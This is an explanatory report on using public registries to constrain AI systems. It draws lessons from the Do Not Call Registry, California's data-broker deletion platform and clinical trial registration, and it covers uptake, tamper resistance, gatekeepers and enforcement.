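# Public registries as a means of constraining AI systems

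## What a registry is and how it can constrain behaviour

A registry, or register, is a list of identified people, things or events that someone maintains so that others can consult it or act on it. Registries exist for companies, land titles, medicines, drivers and laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. The idea is newer in artificial intelligence (AI), where it covers a varied group: lists of artists who refuse to let their work be used to train models, filings that a developer must make before releasing a system, proposed records of where powerful chips are, labels for software agents, and collections of accident reports. People want these lists for many reasons, but a common hope is that they can constrain someone's behaviour. For example, a shop might decline to sell an unregistered model, or a website might turn away an agent for which nobody is responsible.

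GDS's *Registers* (2015), a blog post by the British Government Digital Service, describes a register as an authoritative list with a registrar, a person who maintains it and fixes mistakes at the source. A month later, GDS's *The characteristics of a register* (2015) added that each record needs its own stable identifier, that users need a clear way to challenge an entry, and that outsiders should be able to verify the history of changes. A reader objected to the last requirement because the register of births, deaths and marriages is obviously a register but offers no digital proof of anything. That objection seems right. The identifier is harder to do without, because a company's name can change and people misspell it, while its number stays the same.

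### Four kinds of list

The registries that bear on AI record refusals, regulated things or firms, identities, or events.

In an opt-out registry, people voluntarily record what they refuse to allow. A do-not-call list holds the numbers of people who refuse sales calls, and a do-not-train list holds works whose owners refuse to let companies train models on them. Sales callers and AI companies have to check the registry before they call or train, and they may treat a missing entry as permission.

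The motives for registering are reversed when a registry covers regulated things and firms. The developer of a large model, or the owner of a stock of advanced chips, registers because the law or a customer requires it, and might well prefer not to. In these cases, a missing entry means there is no permission.

A registry of identities ties a name or label to whoever answers for it, as company registration already does. *AI Model Registries* (McKernon, Glasser and colleagues, 2024) explains that a company has to name a representative who can accept legal papers, and that a lawsuit against the company begins when those papers are handed over. Proposals for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, would similarly tie each agent to a responsible person or firm.

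Event registries record what went wrong and with which system. They differ from the other registries in how an entry leads to a consequence.

### Public lists, confidential filings and version control

Registries differ in who may read them. *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026) compares Britain's national register with China's. British departments publish full records of their algorithmic tools on a searchable website, while Chinese regulators collect detailed technical filings from companies and publish only short summaries. *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly, 2023) proposes that developers disclose information only to the government, which would have to keep it confidential.

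McKernon and colleagues also favour secrecy, for reasons beyond protecting trade secrets. Saboteurs could learn from a public entry where the hardware is and who has access to it, and malicious users could learn from the results of capability tests what to try. Their one exception is that anyone should be able to search for a model and learn whether its developer has registered it. GDS had the same idea for private registers, where someone might check, for example, whether a vehicle's registered keeper is over 21 without learning anything else about that person.

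The exception matters because when only officials can read a filing, enforcement is left entirely to them. If customers can get even a yes-or-no answer about the filing, they can refuse to buy.

Software teams use "model registry" to mean something different. *AI Model Registries*, a 2024 review of regulation by the research group Convergence Analysis, warns of the confusion and describes the engineers' version as typically a private database of trained models, used for version control so that developers can compare training runs. A company can keep an excellent registry of this kind without outsiders learning what it contains.

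### Four yardsticks

Governance covers who sets a registry's rules, runs it, pays for it and settles disputes about its entries. McKernon and colleagues want a government agency to run a model registry with little outsourcing. They concede that outside bodies often work faster, but warn that these bodies can acquire conflicts of interest. Their examples are the credit ratings that contributed to the 2008 mortgage crisis and the failings investigators found in Boeing's certification of its aircraft.

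Uptake is the proportion of people and organisations that should join or consult a registry and actually do. Measuring it requires knowing how many should, which a count of entries does not show. The British register held fewer than ten tools in 2022, when registration was voluntary, and roughly eighty by 2025, after it became compulsory for central government. Compulsion probably explains part of the increase but, as Pi and colleagues point out, departments may also have had fewer such tools in 2022, and the register does not show how many are missing now.

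Enforcement covers what happens to people who fail to register, register falsely or ignore an entry, and how often it happens. A large maximum fine is easy to write into a statute, so the frequency of penalties deserves more attention than their size. NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a digest of criminological research from the US National Institute of Justice, concludes that the certainty of being caught deters people far more than the severity of the punishment. That research is about crime and policing, so it supports this point about AI developers only by analogy.

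The remaining criterion, tamper resistance, is how hard it is to enter false records and how hard it is to alter or delete true ones without being noticed. A safeguard against one may not protect against the other.

### False entries and altered entries

Archivists have long distinguished a record's reliability from its authenticity. As Lemieux (2017) explains in *Blockchain and Distributed Ledgers as Trusted Recordkeeping Systems*, a record is reliable if it can stand for the facts it describes, and authentic if it is what it purports to be and nobody has tampered with it. A news article can be authentic, in that the named outlet published it, and still be wrong. Lemieux applied the distinction to blockchains, which are shared ledgers designed so that nobody can change them undetected, and found that they generally protect the integrity of records but do not address their accuracy or reliability.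 The data usually comes from outside the ledger, which preserves it even if it was false when entered.

The British company register shows how false information can enter a registry. According to Companies House's *Then and now* (2025), written by the agency that runs the register, staff used to accept documents with limited verification, and directors could use PO boxes or misleading details to avoid being traced. Making the register unalterable would have preserved the false entries.

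From March 2024 the agency could address this by querying or rejecting filings and removing false information without waiting for a complaint. In the first year its staff removed or queried information affecting 100,400 companies and rejected more than 10,200 suspicious applications. One investigation, into cloned restaurant companies, led them to remove 965 companies and 2,895 fraudulent appointments. A government news release of June 2026, *Progress made in cleaning up Companies House register*, reports that the agency had removed 151,000 company addresses since March 2024. These figures measure the agency's effort but do not give the share of entries that are still false, which a user of the register would want to know.

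A different tool, the tamper-evident log, exposes later changes to a register. *Guaranteeing the integrity of a register* (2015), a post on a British government technology blog, works through an example with five restaurant inspections. Software computes a hash of each report, a short code that would change if anyone changed the report. It then hashes the codes together in pairs, and hashes the results in the same way, until a single code represents the whole register. The registrar signs that code, and signs a new one when new reports arrive. Anyone who kept the old signed code can demand proof that the new register contains all the old reports, in the same order, with additions only at the end. A registrar who had secretly changed an old rating could not produce that proof.

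The log makes bad data easier to find but, as a reader named Ross noticed, does not stop anyone from entering it. Someone also has to keep checking the log for bad data.

Records can also become outdated when nobody updates them. In 2022 two British police forces registered a tool for grading the risk of domestic abuse, and in their entry they promised an impact assessment before the tool went into use. Pi and colleagues found that by 2025 the forces had neither added the assessment nor updated the entry, and that only other sources showed the project was on hold. A duty to update entries by a deadline helps, provided someone notices when the deadline passes. Neither checks at filing nor a log would have caught the missing updates.

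### From an entry to a consequence

A registry constrains behaviour only if someone consults it and acts differently as a result. The law can require this of people other than the wrongdoer. Kraakman's *Gatekeepers* (1986) is the classic account of gatekeeper liability, which the state imposes on private parties who can disrupt misconduct by withholding their cooperation. For registries, a gatekeeper is a party, such as a web browser, a scientific journal or an app store, that refuses to deal with anything not properly registered.

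McKernon and colleagues list several precedents, including banks, which must verify who their customers are; American pharmacies, which must check that a licensed practitioner wrote a prescription for a controlled drug; and employers who use the E-Verify system to confirm that a worker may work in the United States. Hadfield and colleagues would make it unlawful to use an unregistered large model, as well as to deploy one, so that customers ask developers for evidence of registration. McKernon and colleagues expect this approach to work best between businesses, because prosecuting every member of the public who uses an unregistered chatbot would waste public money.

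Some gatekeepers have more leverage than others. *The New Gatekeepers*, an article in the *Virginia Law Review*, observes that an auditor who refuses to sign off on a client's report can lose the client. A very large firm that polices its suppliers or app developers does not face this risk, because it can cut them off, which can devastate their businesses. The article suggests that this leverage could help regulators who are short of money, but warns that a badly designed scheme could create broad, unaccountable authority.

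For a registry that backs a rule, simple arithmetic shows how much depends on these later steps. Take all the breaches of the rule. The share that meets a consequence is the product of four smaller shares:

share with a consequence = listed × truthful × checked × sanctioned

The share of breaches that lead to a sanction through a registry is the product of four shares. The first is the share of breaches in which the relevant person, firm or thing is on the registry. The second is the share of those in which the entry is true. The third is the share of those in which someone checks the entry when deciding whether to buy, host or call. The fourth is the share of those in which a sanction follows. Each share is conditional on the ones before it, so they can be multiplied even if they are not independent.

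Now some purely illustrative numbers. Out of 1,000 breaches, suppose 90% involve a listed party, 80% of those entries are truthful, someone checks half of the truthful ones, and a sanction follows in a fifth of the checked cases. That leaves 900, then 720, then 360, then 72:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.072

About 7% of breaches in this example meet a consequence, even though the registry's coverage and accuracy seem fairly good. If gatekeepers checked every time and a sanction followed in 80% of cases, the share would be 0.9 × 0.8 × 1 × 0.8 = 0.576, or about 58%, which is eight times as high. Perfect coverage and accuracy, with no change in how often gatekeepers check or sanctions follow, would raise it only to 10%. This result depends on the example's starting values. A registry with diligent gatekeepers and hardly any entries would need to add entries instead.

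The product is a simplification in other ways too. It counts every unlisted case as an escape, which overstates escapes where a gatekeeper refuses anything not on the list. The shares also affect each other. Developers have more reason to register when customers insist on it, and more reason to distort an entry when heavy penalties depend on what it contains.

Incident databases constrain behaviour by informing people, rather than by giving them grounds to refuse something. After reading a report, an engineer elsewhere may find the same fault before it does damage, or a regulator may see that five odd events have one cause. The law may punish a company for failing to report, but the restraint comes mostly from what readers do with the information. A database's effectiveness therefore depends on how many events people report and whether anyone changes course as a result.

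### Why scale matters with AI

AI puts pressure on all four shares at once. Companies House checks the identities of human beings, and nearly 4 million had verified themselves within about seven months of the requirement's start in November 2025. Each of them is one person, whereas an AI agent is software that its user can copy. *Accountable yet Anonymous AI Agents* (2026), a paper on agent identity in China, notes that agents are cheap to create and cross the boundaries between organisations, which makes responsibility harder to assign than with ordinary software. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) adds that there is no dependable way to pick out one agent among thousands with the same structure.

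*How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a case involving dozens of models, running instances, agents and subagents. It distinguishes the "thin" problem of finding the human responsible for them from the "thick" problem of holding the agents themselves liable. A registry entry for the underlying model may not solve even the thin problem if the harm came from one of thousands of copies controlled by different people.

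Developers also change their products quickly. McKernon and colleagues propose that developers confirm or correct their entries twice a year, which keeps the paperwork light but means an entry may be out of date for months. GDS thought that changes to a register should take hours at most. Someone must decide when an altered model counts as a new one, and a reader of the Convergence Analysis review worried that companies would misuse that choice if regulators left it to them.

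AI systems have too many copies and versions for clerks to look up, so software has to do it. That software needs a way to confirm that the system it is checking is the one in the record. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) finds no such link in the European Union's registration requirement for high-risk AI, where nothing ties a system's behaviour when it runs to the contents of its entry.

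## Consumer opt-out lists: Do Not Call and California's data deletion platform

The best-known opt-out registry is probably the US National Do Not Call Registry, where people have registered to refuse sales calls since 2003. In 2026 California opened a comparable service for people who do not want companies to trade in their personal data. Both are free, and both pass a refusal on to companies the person may never have heard of. The main difference is that California also keeps a list of the companies that must comply.

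### How the Do Not Call Registry works

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, wrote the registry's rules, and a contractor maintains the list for it. People add a number online or by calling a toll-free line from the phone they want to list. According to the FTC's *Biennial Report to Congress* on fiscal years 2024 and 2025, the registry held more than 10 million numbers after four days and almost 52 million by the end of September 2003. Entries were originally set to expire after five years, but Congress removed that limit in 2008, before any had expired.

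Permanent entries become outdated because phone companies reassign old numbers to new customers. Every month the contractor looks for numbers that phone companies have disconnected and reassigned. It deletes a number only if both the name and the address on the account have changed, so people who keep their number when switching phone companies stay on the list. Disconnected numbers that have not been reassigned also stay, so the total somewhat overstates how many working phones the registry covers.

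Telemarketers and sellers must remove listed numbers from their call lists at least every 31 days, according to *The National Do Not Call Registry Data Book* (2025), the FTC's yearly statistical report. A newly listed person may therefore get lawful sales calls for another month. A company can download the numbers in up to five area codes for free. In fiscal 2021, each additional area code cost $66 a year, up to a maximum of $18,044 for the whole country. In fiscal 2025, 1,834 organisations paid a total of $17.7 million, and another 7,182 stayed within the free allowance.

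Political campaigns, pollsters and charities asking for donations do not have to consult the Do Not Call list, although some do so voluntarily. A company may also call people on the list if it has an "established business relationship" with them, which lasts 18 months after a purchase or three months after an inquiry about a product. Since 2015, the company has had to prove that the relationship exists.

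Some companies have tried to stretch these exceptions by arguing that filling in a sweepstakes form makes someone a customer, or by buying names from "lead generators", firms that collect and sell information about people's interests. More recently, websites that the FTC calls consent farms have offered free prizes or job opportunities and tricked visitors into apparently agreeing to calls from hundreds of companies. The FTC rejects these practices and has sued over them, but because the list alone does not show whether a call was lawful, it must investigate how the company obtained the number in each case.

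A seller who ignores the registry risks a civil penalty for every call, and the maximum is now more than $50,000.

### Complaints are a poor measure of calls

The FTC publishes yearly totals of listed numbers, complaints and organisations that accessed the list. Its fiscal years end on September 30.

| Fiscal year | Active numbers | All complaints | Complaints about robocalls | Organisations accessing the list |
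|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 244.3 million | 5.01 million | 3.43 million | 12,107 |
| 2022 | 246.8 million | 3.05 million | 1.84 million | 11,185 |
| 2023 | 249.5 million | 2.12 million | 1.16 million | 10,347 |
| 2024 | 253.7 million | 2.09 million | 1.10 million | 9,418 |
| 2025 | 258.5 million | 2.62 million | 1.60 million | 9,725 |

Between 2021 and 2024, complaints fell by 58% while the number of phone numbers on the Do Not Call list grew by 4%. The following year, complaints rose by a quarter and listings by 2%. Something other than the size of the list must have caused these swings.

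Robocalls, which play a recorded message, account for about four-fifths of the fall in complaints up to 2024 and 94% of the rise in 2025. A sales robocall is illegal whether or not the number is on the registry, unless the person called has given written permission. So most of the change in complaints comes from calls that would be illegal even without the registry. Complaints about live callers are better evidence about the registry, because the FTC accepts them only if the number is listed. These fell from 1.10 million in 2021 to 0.80 million in 2025, a drop of 27%.

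Even this figure counts complaints rather than calls. The FTC does not verify the complaints, and some people report lawful calls because they have forgotten buying something or do not recognise the name of a company's affiliate. Others have stopped answering unknown numbers and have nothing to report. In a news release on the 2025 figures, the FTC wrote that "unwanted calls remain about 48% lower" than in 2021, but the 48% fall was in complaints. State complaint figures can also be unstable. Delaware had the most complaints per head in fiscal 2024, according to that year's FTC release, and ranked twentieth a year later, although its number of listed phones had grown by only about 1%.

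Complaints also don't measure the registry's successes, because nobody writes to the FTC when a company deletes a listed number and never calls it. The registry may well prevent a great many calls. Over a thousand organisations a year pay for the list, and it is hard to see why they would if they all meant to ignore it. Measuring how many calls it prevents would require logging the calls people received before and after they registered, and comparing them with calls to similar people who did not register.

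The number of organisations using the list is just as hard to interpret. It fell by a fifth between 2021 and 2025, perhaps because fewer companies sell by phone now or because more of them skip the list. Many states, including California and Florida, require telephone sellers to register, but there is no complete national register, so the 9,725 can't be compared with the total number of sellers.

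### Callers who disguise their number

Companies with an address, a bank account and a reputation have good reasons to respect the registry, but scammers selling fake debt relief from abroad have no good reason to do so as long as nobody can find them.

Technology has made such callers harder to trace and their calls cheaper to make. The FTC points to internet telephony, which lets people make large numbers of calls from anywhere in the world for very little money, and to "spoofing", which makes a false number appear on the recipient's phone. Monthly robocall complaints to the agency rose from about 63,000 around the end of 2009 to more than 375,000 in fiscal 2017, even as the registry kept growing.

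A complaint about a spoofed call may name a number that belongs to nobody, or to an innocent person. Congress responded at the end of 2019 with the TRACED Act, under which the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) made phone companies adopt STIR/SHAKEN. In this system, the company where a call starts attaches a digital signature that shows how much the company knows about the call's origin. There are three levels: the company knows the customer and the customer's right to use the number, only the customer, or only where the call entered its network. The company that delivers the call checks the signature and can warn the recipient or treat the call as suspicious.

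The signature helps investigators trace a call because it shows which company vouched for the call. It does not show whether the caller has consulted the registry, and a scammer who rents a number in the ordinary way can get a valid signature.

The call-signing system also has a technical gap, because older networks cannot carry the signature. A call loses it if any part of the route runs over old equipment. The FCC required the system only on internet-based networks, by June 30, 2021, with later deadlines for some small companies. In April 2025 it proposed rules to end delays in authenticating calls on older networks, and in October it sought comments on moving all connections between phone companies to internet technology.

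Call blocking developed alongside authentication, partly with the FTC's encouragement. In 2012 the agency offered a $50,000 prize for the best way to block robocalls and received 798 entries. One of the winners, Nomorobo, went on sale the next year and reports having blocked nearly 4.1 billion calls. All the major phone companies now offer blocking or filtering to at least some customers. Since 2017 the FTC has also published complaints daily, including the number that appeared on the recipient's phone. Several blocking companies say this helps them recognise abusive callers, so a complaint can be useful even if no lawsuit follows, though less so when the number was false.

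Under a February 2025 FCC order, every phone company along a call's route must block calls that appear to come from numbers on a "do-not-originate" list, which includes unassigned numbers.

The FCC also runs the Robocall Mitigation Database, in which phone companies certify what they do against illegal robocalls. In August and September 2025, the FCC removed more than 1,300 companies for failing to keep accurate certifications. Other phone companies must then stop accepting calls from the removed companies, which effectively cuts them off from the American network without anyone having to find the person who placed a particular call. This may be the most forceful registry in the system, though it lists phone companies rather than consumers or sellers.

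How much all this has reduced illegal calling is unclear. The FTC's report to Congress attributes the fall in robocall complaints since 2017 "in part" to law enforcement, but the agency's January 2026 news release about the report omits "in part". The FTC has pursued companies that help illegal callers, including internet phone companies and makers of dialling software, and in July 2023 it announced a sweep of more than 180 actions with over 100 federal and state partners. But call authentication and blocking spread during the same years and could also have reduced complaints. The legal strategy also met an obstacle in March 2024, when a federal judge found one internet phone company immune under Section 230, the statute that protects online services from liability for what others communicate through them.

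### What violators have paid

Since 2003 the FTC has filed 173 telemarketing lawsuits, about eight a year, against 570 companies and 449 individuals. It has collected nearly $400 million from them. The agency alleges that these defendants were responsible for billions of unwanted calls. Even if there were only two billion calls, the FTC has collected less than 20 cents per call, while the maximum penalty is more than $50,000 per call.

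The FTC has collected $400 million over 22 years from those it sued, an average of about $18 million a year. Organisations paid roughly the same amount for access to the registry in fiscal 2025.

An unpaid penalty costs the violator little, and defendants in this business may have spent the money, moved it abroad or never had much of it. The amount collected therefore reflects the pressure on them better than the amount a court orders, though it misses some of the deterrent because a lawsuit can also shut an operation down.

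### California's two lists

California's Delete Act covers data brokers, businesses that knowingly collect and sell personal information about people with whom they have no direct relationship. Few people could name the brokers that hold their data, let alone write to each one, so the act combines a register of brokers with a single place to request deletion from all of them.

Each January, every business that operated as a data broker in the previous year must register with the California Privacy Protection Agency, known as CalPrivacy. Technology Law's *California's DROP Era Enforcement Begins*, a law firm's account of recent cases, gives the annual fee as $6,000. The fee pays for both the register and the deletion platform. A broker must also disclose whether it collected certain sensitive information, such as precise location or reproductive health data, and whether it shared or sold data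 to certain kinds of recipient, including foreign adversaries, law enforcement and developers of generative AI.

To use California's Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), a person first proves California residence through a system run by a separate state department. DROP keeps only the result. The user then enters a name, email address and phone number, and can add identifiers for a phone or a car. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026), DROP hashes these details, turning them into scrambled codes. Brokers hash their own records the same way and look for matches, so in principle they learn only about people whose data they already hold.

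California's hashed list reveals less than the Do Not Call Registry, which gives phone numbers to anyone entitled to download them. But hashing offers less protection when there are few possible inputs. There are only ten billion ten-digit phone numbers, so a broker determined to misuse the list could hash them all and see which ones appear on it.

Since August 1, 2026, brokers have had to retrieve requests at least once every 45 days and process them. Under CalPrivacy's *Text of Regulations*, signing in without downloading the deletion list does not count as retrieving requests. A broker may take up to 45 days to collect a request and another 45 to process it, so a user can wait up to 90 days for the result.

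California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 883* (2026) shortens both periods to 30 days, for a maximum of about 60 days. The governor has signed it, according to Technology Law's *California Legislation* (2026). The law should take effect on January 1, 2027, the default date for California laws without an urgency clause.

After a single request, the broker must delete the person's data in every cycle, in case it has acquired the data again, and generally may not sell any new data about that person. A broker that cannot verify a request must treat it as an opt-out from sale instead of a deletion request. Users can exempt particular brokers from their request. The law also exempts some data, including information from public records and information that people gave the company themselves.

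Fines accumulate daily. Failing to register costs a broker $200 a day, and failing to process deletions costs $200 per request per day, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes. The second rate grows with the number of refusals. Barnes & Thornburg's *California's DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live*, another law firm's analysis, works through the case of a broker that holds data on 5,000 people who have asked for deletion and ignores them all for 45 days:

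5,000 requests × $200 × 45 days = $45 million

### DROP's first months

By the beginning of October 2026, more than 550,000 Californians, about 1.4% of the state's population, had signed up for DROP, and more than 650 brokers had registered. The Do Not Call Registry holds 28.9 million Californian phone numbers, or about 74 for every 100 residents. The comparison is rough, because that registry has had 23 years to grow and many people list more than one number, but joining DROP does take more effort. Users have to prove residence and verify their contact details. The stricter procedure makes sense because a false deletion request could erase records that someone wanted to keep, whereas adding a stranger's number to the Do Not Call Registry only spares them some sales calls.

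CalPrivacy also reported that at least one broker had deleted information for 99% of users, and that 100 or more had done so for 70%. It described these as results from three months of processing, though only two months had passed since August 1. The figures are encouraging, but they rely on what brokers reported to the platform. A broker reports each record as deleted, exempt, opted out, not found or pending, and a false "not found" looks the same as a true one. The figures also don't show how many brokers failed to delete data they should have, since most brokers may never have held data on a given user.

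Independent audits may help starting in 2028, when each broker must begin hiring an outside auditor every three years and giving the report to CalPrivacy on request. CalPrivacy's *Text of Proposed Regulations* (2026), which went before the agency's board in August, contains draft rules for these audits. Until the audits begin, CalPrivacy will depend on its own investigators to catch a broker that collects all the deletion lists on time but misreports what it did with them.

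CalPrivacy has been stricter about false entries in the broker register. *Accuracy of Data Broker Registration Information* (2026), an industry advisory from the agency's enforcement staff, warns that wrong information costs a broker $200 for each day it appears, and that the law makes no exception for honest mistakes. According to Barnes & Thornburg, the agency fined three brokers in June 2026 over errors in their entries, although they had registered on time and corrected the errors voluntarily. Such strictness should make brokers check their forms carefully, but it could also discourage them from admitting mistakes that the agency would probably never have found.

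The penalties CalPrivacy announced in August and early September, just after processing began, concerned late registration rather than ignored deletion requests. LocateSmarter, an Iowa company, had to pay $116,490, including $30,600 for failing to register on time. The case also involved its demand that people provide part of their Social Security number to opt out (CalPrivacy, 2026). Cybba agreed to pay $52,400, according to *California Data Broker Developments*, a summary by the law firm Rutan. SalesIntel had to pay $36,400, or $200 a day for 182 days, which seems modest for a business that offers more than 200 million professional contacts.

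On November 17, CalPrivacy's *Vehicle Rental Services Company Hertz to Pay $1.55 Million CCPA Fine* (2026) reported 17 enforcement actions against data brokers to date, most of them from before August. With more than 650 brokers registered, that is a much higher rate than the FTC can manage against telephone sellers, though the comparison is unfair to the FTC, which has to look for callers all over the world. The harder test of enforcement will be the first broker that registers properly but doesn't process deletion requests. Industry representatives have asked for limited enforcement during DROP's first year, according to Cybersecurity Law Report's *Steps to Address California's Intricate DROP Mandates As Data Broker Cases Grow*. In its announcement of the SalesIntel fine, CalPrivacy (2026) told brokers that their exposure was increasing now that processing had started.

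### What the list of brokers adds

A company that has never downloaded the Do Not Call list may make no sales calls, so the FTC cannot infer wrongdoing from the missing download. CalPrivacy, by contrast, has a list of the data brokers that must collect deletion requests and a platform where they must collect them. A registered broker that goes more than 45 days without retrieving the requests has broken the law, and the agency can discover this without waiting for a complaint.

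People notice an unwanted sales call when they answer the phone, but they cannot see whether a data broker has kept their file, so they can hardly complain if it has. If a list of refusals came with no list of brokers and no duty on brokers to report back, almost nobody could notice a breach. Refusals of AI training raise the same difficulty, since an artist cannot easily see what a company has trained on.

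The list of brokers also makes refusing easier, because one request reaches every registered broker, including those that register next year, and the user does not need to know their names. The request does not reach unregistered brokers, which avoid the fee, the disclosures and the deletion requests until someone notices them. California can now more easily supervise the brokers it knows about, but it still has to find the rest. In November 2025 CalPrivacy set up a strike force to find them, according to Inside Privacy's *CalPrivacy Announces $45,000 Fine Against Data Broker for Delete Act Violations*. The companies CalPrivacy has fined for not registering include Datamasters, which had been selling lists of people with Alzheimer's disease and other conditions.

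Companies that buy personal data could help find unregistered brokers by refusing to deal with them. The act's deletion rules impose duties on brokers and, through them, on their contractors, but not on their customers. An unregistered broker can therefore keep selling data until CalPrivacy catches it. By contrast, a phone company that the FCC removes from its database loses its connection to the rest of the American network.

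## Clinical trial registries: what made researchers register

An unpublished clinical trial is as hard for outsiders to notice as a data broker's files. For decades, companies and universities could keep quiet about trials that went badly. Sim and Detmer (2005), in *Beyond Trial Registration*, describe two cases that had recently become public. In 2004 GlaxoSmithKline settled a $2.5 million lawsuit over its suppression of results showing that the antidepressant paroxetine increased suicidal thoughts in children. Merck and Pfizer were then criticized for withholding evidence that painkillers such as Vioxx raised the risk of heart disease.

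A published trial can mislead too. Researchers usually measure many things, such as deaths, strokes and blood pressure. If they decide which one to feature after seeing the data, chance will often give them something to celebrate. Under the usual statistical test, a useless drug has a 2.5% chance of looking significantly beneficial on any one measure. With 20 independent measures, the chance that at least one of them looks beneficial is much higher:

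1 − 0.975^20 ≈ 0.40

Real measures tend to move together, which lowers the figure, but it stays well above 2.5%.

Registering a trial before it begins makes it easier to detect unpublished results and switched outcomes. Researchers enter the treatment they will test and the primary outcome, which is the main measure of whether the trial succeeds, ideally with a time frame, such as deaths within 180 days. If no results ever appear, anyone can see that they are missing. If the published paper features a different outcome, a reader can discover this by comparing the paper with the entry. Researchers may edit their entries at any time, so the American registry, ClinicalTrials.gov, keeps dated copies of the earlier versions public. Researchers can still switch outcomes, and registration reveals the switch only if someone makes the comparison.

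### The journals' rule

A 1997 law required registration of some American trials, and the National Library of Medicine opened ClinicalTrials.gov in 2000 to carry it out. The law covered only trials testing whether a treatment worked against a serious or life-threatening condition, and only if the sponsor was working under an application to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines. Sponsors did not always comply with it.

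In September 2004 the International Committee of Medical Journal Editors announced that its 11 member journals, among them the *New England Journal of Medicine*, would consider a trial for publication only if the researchers had registered it before enrolling the first patient. The rule, which *Update on Trials Registration* (De Angelis, Drazen and colleagues, 2005) restated the following spring, applied to trials starting from July 2005. Researchers with older trials had until September 13 to register them, according to BioCentury's *Journals to require trial registration* (2004), and early studies of toxicity were exempt. *ICMJE’s Statement on Clinical Trial Registration* says the registry had to be free to search, open to anyone who wanted to register and run by a non-profit organisation, with some way of checking entries that people had questioned. At first only ClinicalTrials.gov met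 these conditions.

The number of studies on ClinicalTrials.gov rose 73% between May 20 and October 11, 2005, from 13,153 to 22,714. *Trial Registration at ClinicalTrials.gov between May and October 2005* (Zarin, Tse and Ide, 2005) breaks down the growth in trials of treatments by who registered them.

| Who registered the trial | May 20, 2005 | October 11, 2005 | Times as many |
|---|---|---|---|
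| Federal agencies | 8,688 | 9,796 | 1.1 |
| Companies | 2,064 | 4,734 | 2.3 |
| Universities, foundations and others | 273 | 4,825 | 17.7 |
| Total | 11,025 | 19,355 | 1.8 |

There was no comparison group, and the drug scandals had already increased public pressure for openness. But registrations spiked in the weeks around the journals' September 13 deadline, and it is hard to think of another explanation for that timing. Companies also registered many trials that the law did not cover. Their entries for trials outside the FDA's new-drug applications rose from 77 to 1,348.

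Much of the rush consisted of late registrations of existing trials. *Calcium Supplementation Increases Blood Creatinine Concentration in a Randomized Controlled Trial* reports on a trial that first received ethics approval in August 2003. The investigators registered it on September 7, 2005, six days before the deadline, and say this was when they "first became aware of the opportunity for trial registration".

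### Vague entries and late ones

Some companies registered trials without revealing much. In May 2005, 120 of Merck's 132 entries described the treatment only in general terms such as "investigational drug". By October only one of its 184 entries lacked a specific name, but 21% of GlaxoSmithKline's were still uninformative. The law required companies to fill in the treatment name but did not specify how informative it had to be, so the registry's staff had little power to insist on more.

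The primary outcome mattered more for catching switched outcomes, but ClinicalTrials.gov let companies leave it blank, which they did in 24% of the 2,670 treatment trials they registered that summer. Pfizer filled in the field for 221 of its 224 trials, and Novartis for 8 of its 239. Zarin and colleagues examined completed entries from the ten largest companies and found that 17% were vague, a problem that, like the blank fields, would not show up in a count of registrations.

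The journals did not always enforce their rule, either. *Surgical trials and trial registers* looked at 103 randomised trials in journals whose instructions to authors required registration. Eighteen of the trials were not registered at all. Of the other 85, 45 were registered after recruitment had begun and only 15 clearly before, while most of the rest were registered in the month recruitment began. Late registration lets researchers look at early data before they declare an outcome.

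The dates at least show when a trial was registered late. *Comparing different techniques of uterine artery occlusion during laparoscopic myomectomy*, a report of an Egyptian trial of fibroid surgery, gives October 2024 as the date of ethics approval and December 2025 as the date of submission to the registry. The report calls the registration retrospective, and a journal published it anyway. A larger sample suggests that registering in advance has spread, though not everywhere. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* found that researchers had registered 64% of 1,091 trials in advance. Main data collection for those trials ended between 2014 and 2017, about a decade after the journals' rule took effect.

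### Did registration change the results?

If researchers used to pick flattering outcomes, fewer trials should succeed once researchers have to name the outcome in advance. Kaplan and Irvin (2015) tested this in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, using 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Seventeen of the 30 trials published before 2000 (57%) found a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 published from 2000 on (8%). Investigators had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

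Kaplan and Irvin considered several other explanations:

- Newer trials might have compared drugs with effective treatments instead of placebos, but the share using placebos hardly changed (60% before 2000 and 64% after).
- Industry involvement was very common in the later trials, but they expected it to favour positive results.
- Journals prefer positive findings, but researchers publish nearly all trials of this size, whatever the result.
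- Fewer good heart drugs may have been in development, but nearly all these trials tested treatments that had already shown promise in earlier studies.
- Routine heart care has improved, which makes it harder for any new treatment to add a benefit. They accepted this as a possible alternative.

The institute had also become more involved in designing and running its trials, so Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused the drop.

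Their most persuasive evidence comes from within the later group. In 12 of the 25 trials, the researchers reported a significant benefit on some cardiovascular measure other than the primary outcome. If they had been free to choose the primary outcome after seeing the results, almost half of these trials might have passed as successes, close to the earlier 57%.

Kaplan and Irvin counted a trial as preregistered if it was registered before publication, even if enrolment had already begun. Their table shows that 18 of the 25 later trials were first funded before 2000, the year ClinicalTrials.gov opened. For most of those 18, registration probably came too late to influence the original choice of outcome, though it could still discourage researchers from switching outcomes at the end. Because all the later trials and none of the earlier ones were registered, the data cannot separate the effect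 of registration from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Both the 57% and the 8% also look unusual for large trials. Among the 120 very large trials in *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials*, 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment. Registration probably accounts for some of the fall, but these trials cannot show how much.

### A legal duty to post results

Registering a trial makes its existence public, but not its results. In 2007 Congress required sponsors of certain trials to post their results on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of the last measurement of the primary outcome. Disagreement over which trials this covered lasted until the government issued detailed rules, which took effect in 2017. The first results under those rules were due in January 2018.

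DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020), in *Compliance With Legal Requirement To Report Clinical Trial Results On ClinicalTrials.gov*, downloaded the whole registry and identified the trials whose results were due. By September 2019 there were 4,209. Sponsors had posted results for 2,686 of them (63.8%), including 1,722 (40.9%) on time. The on-time share had stopped improving more than a year earlier.

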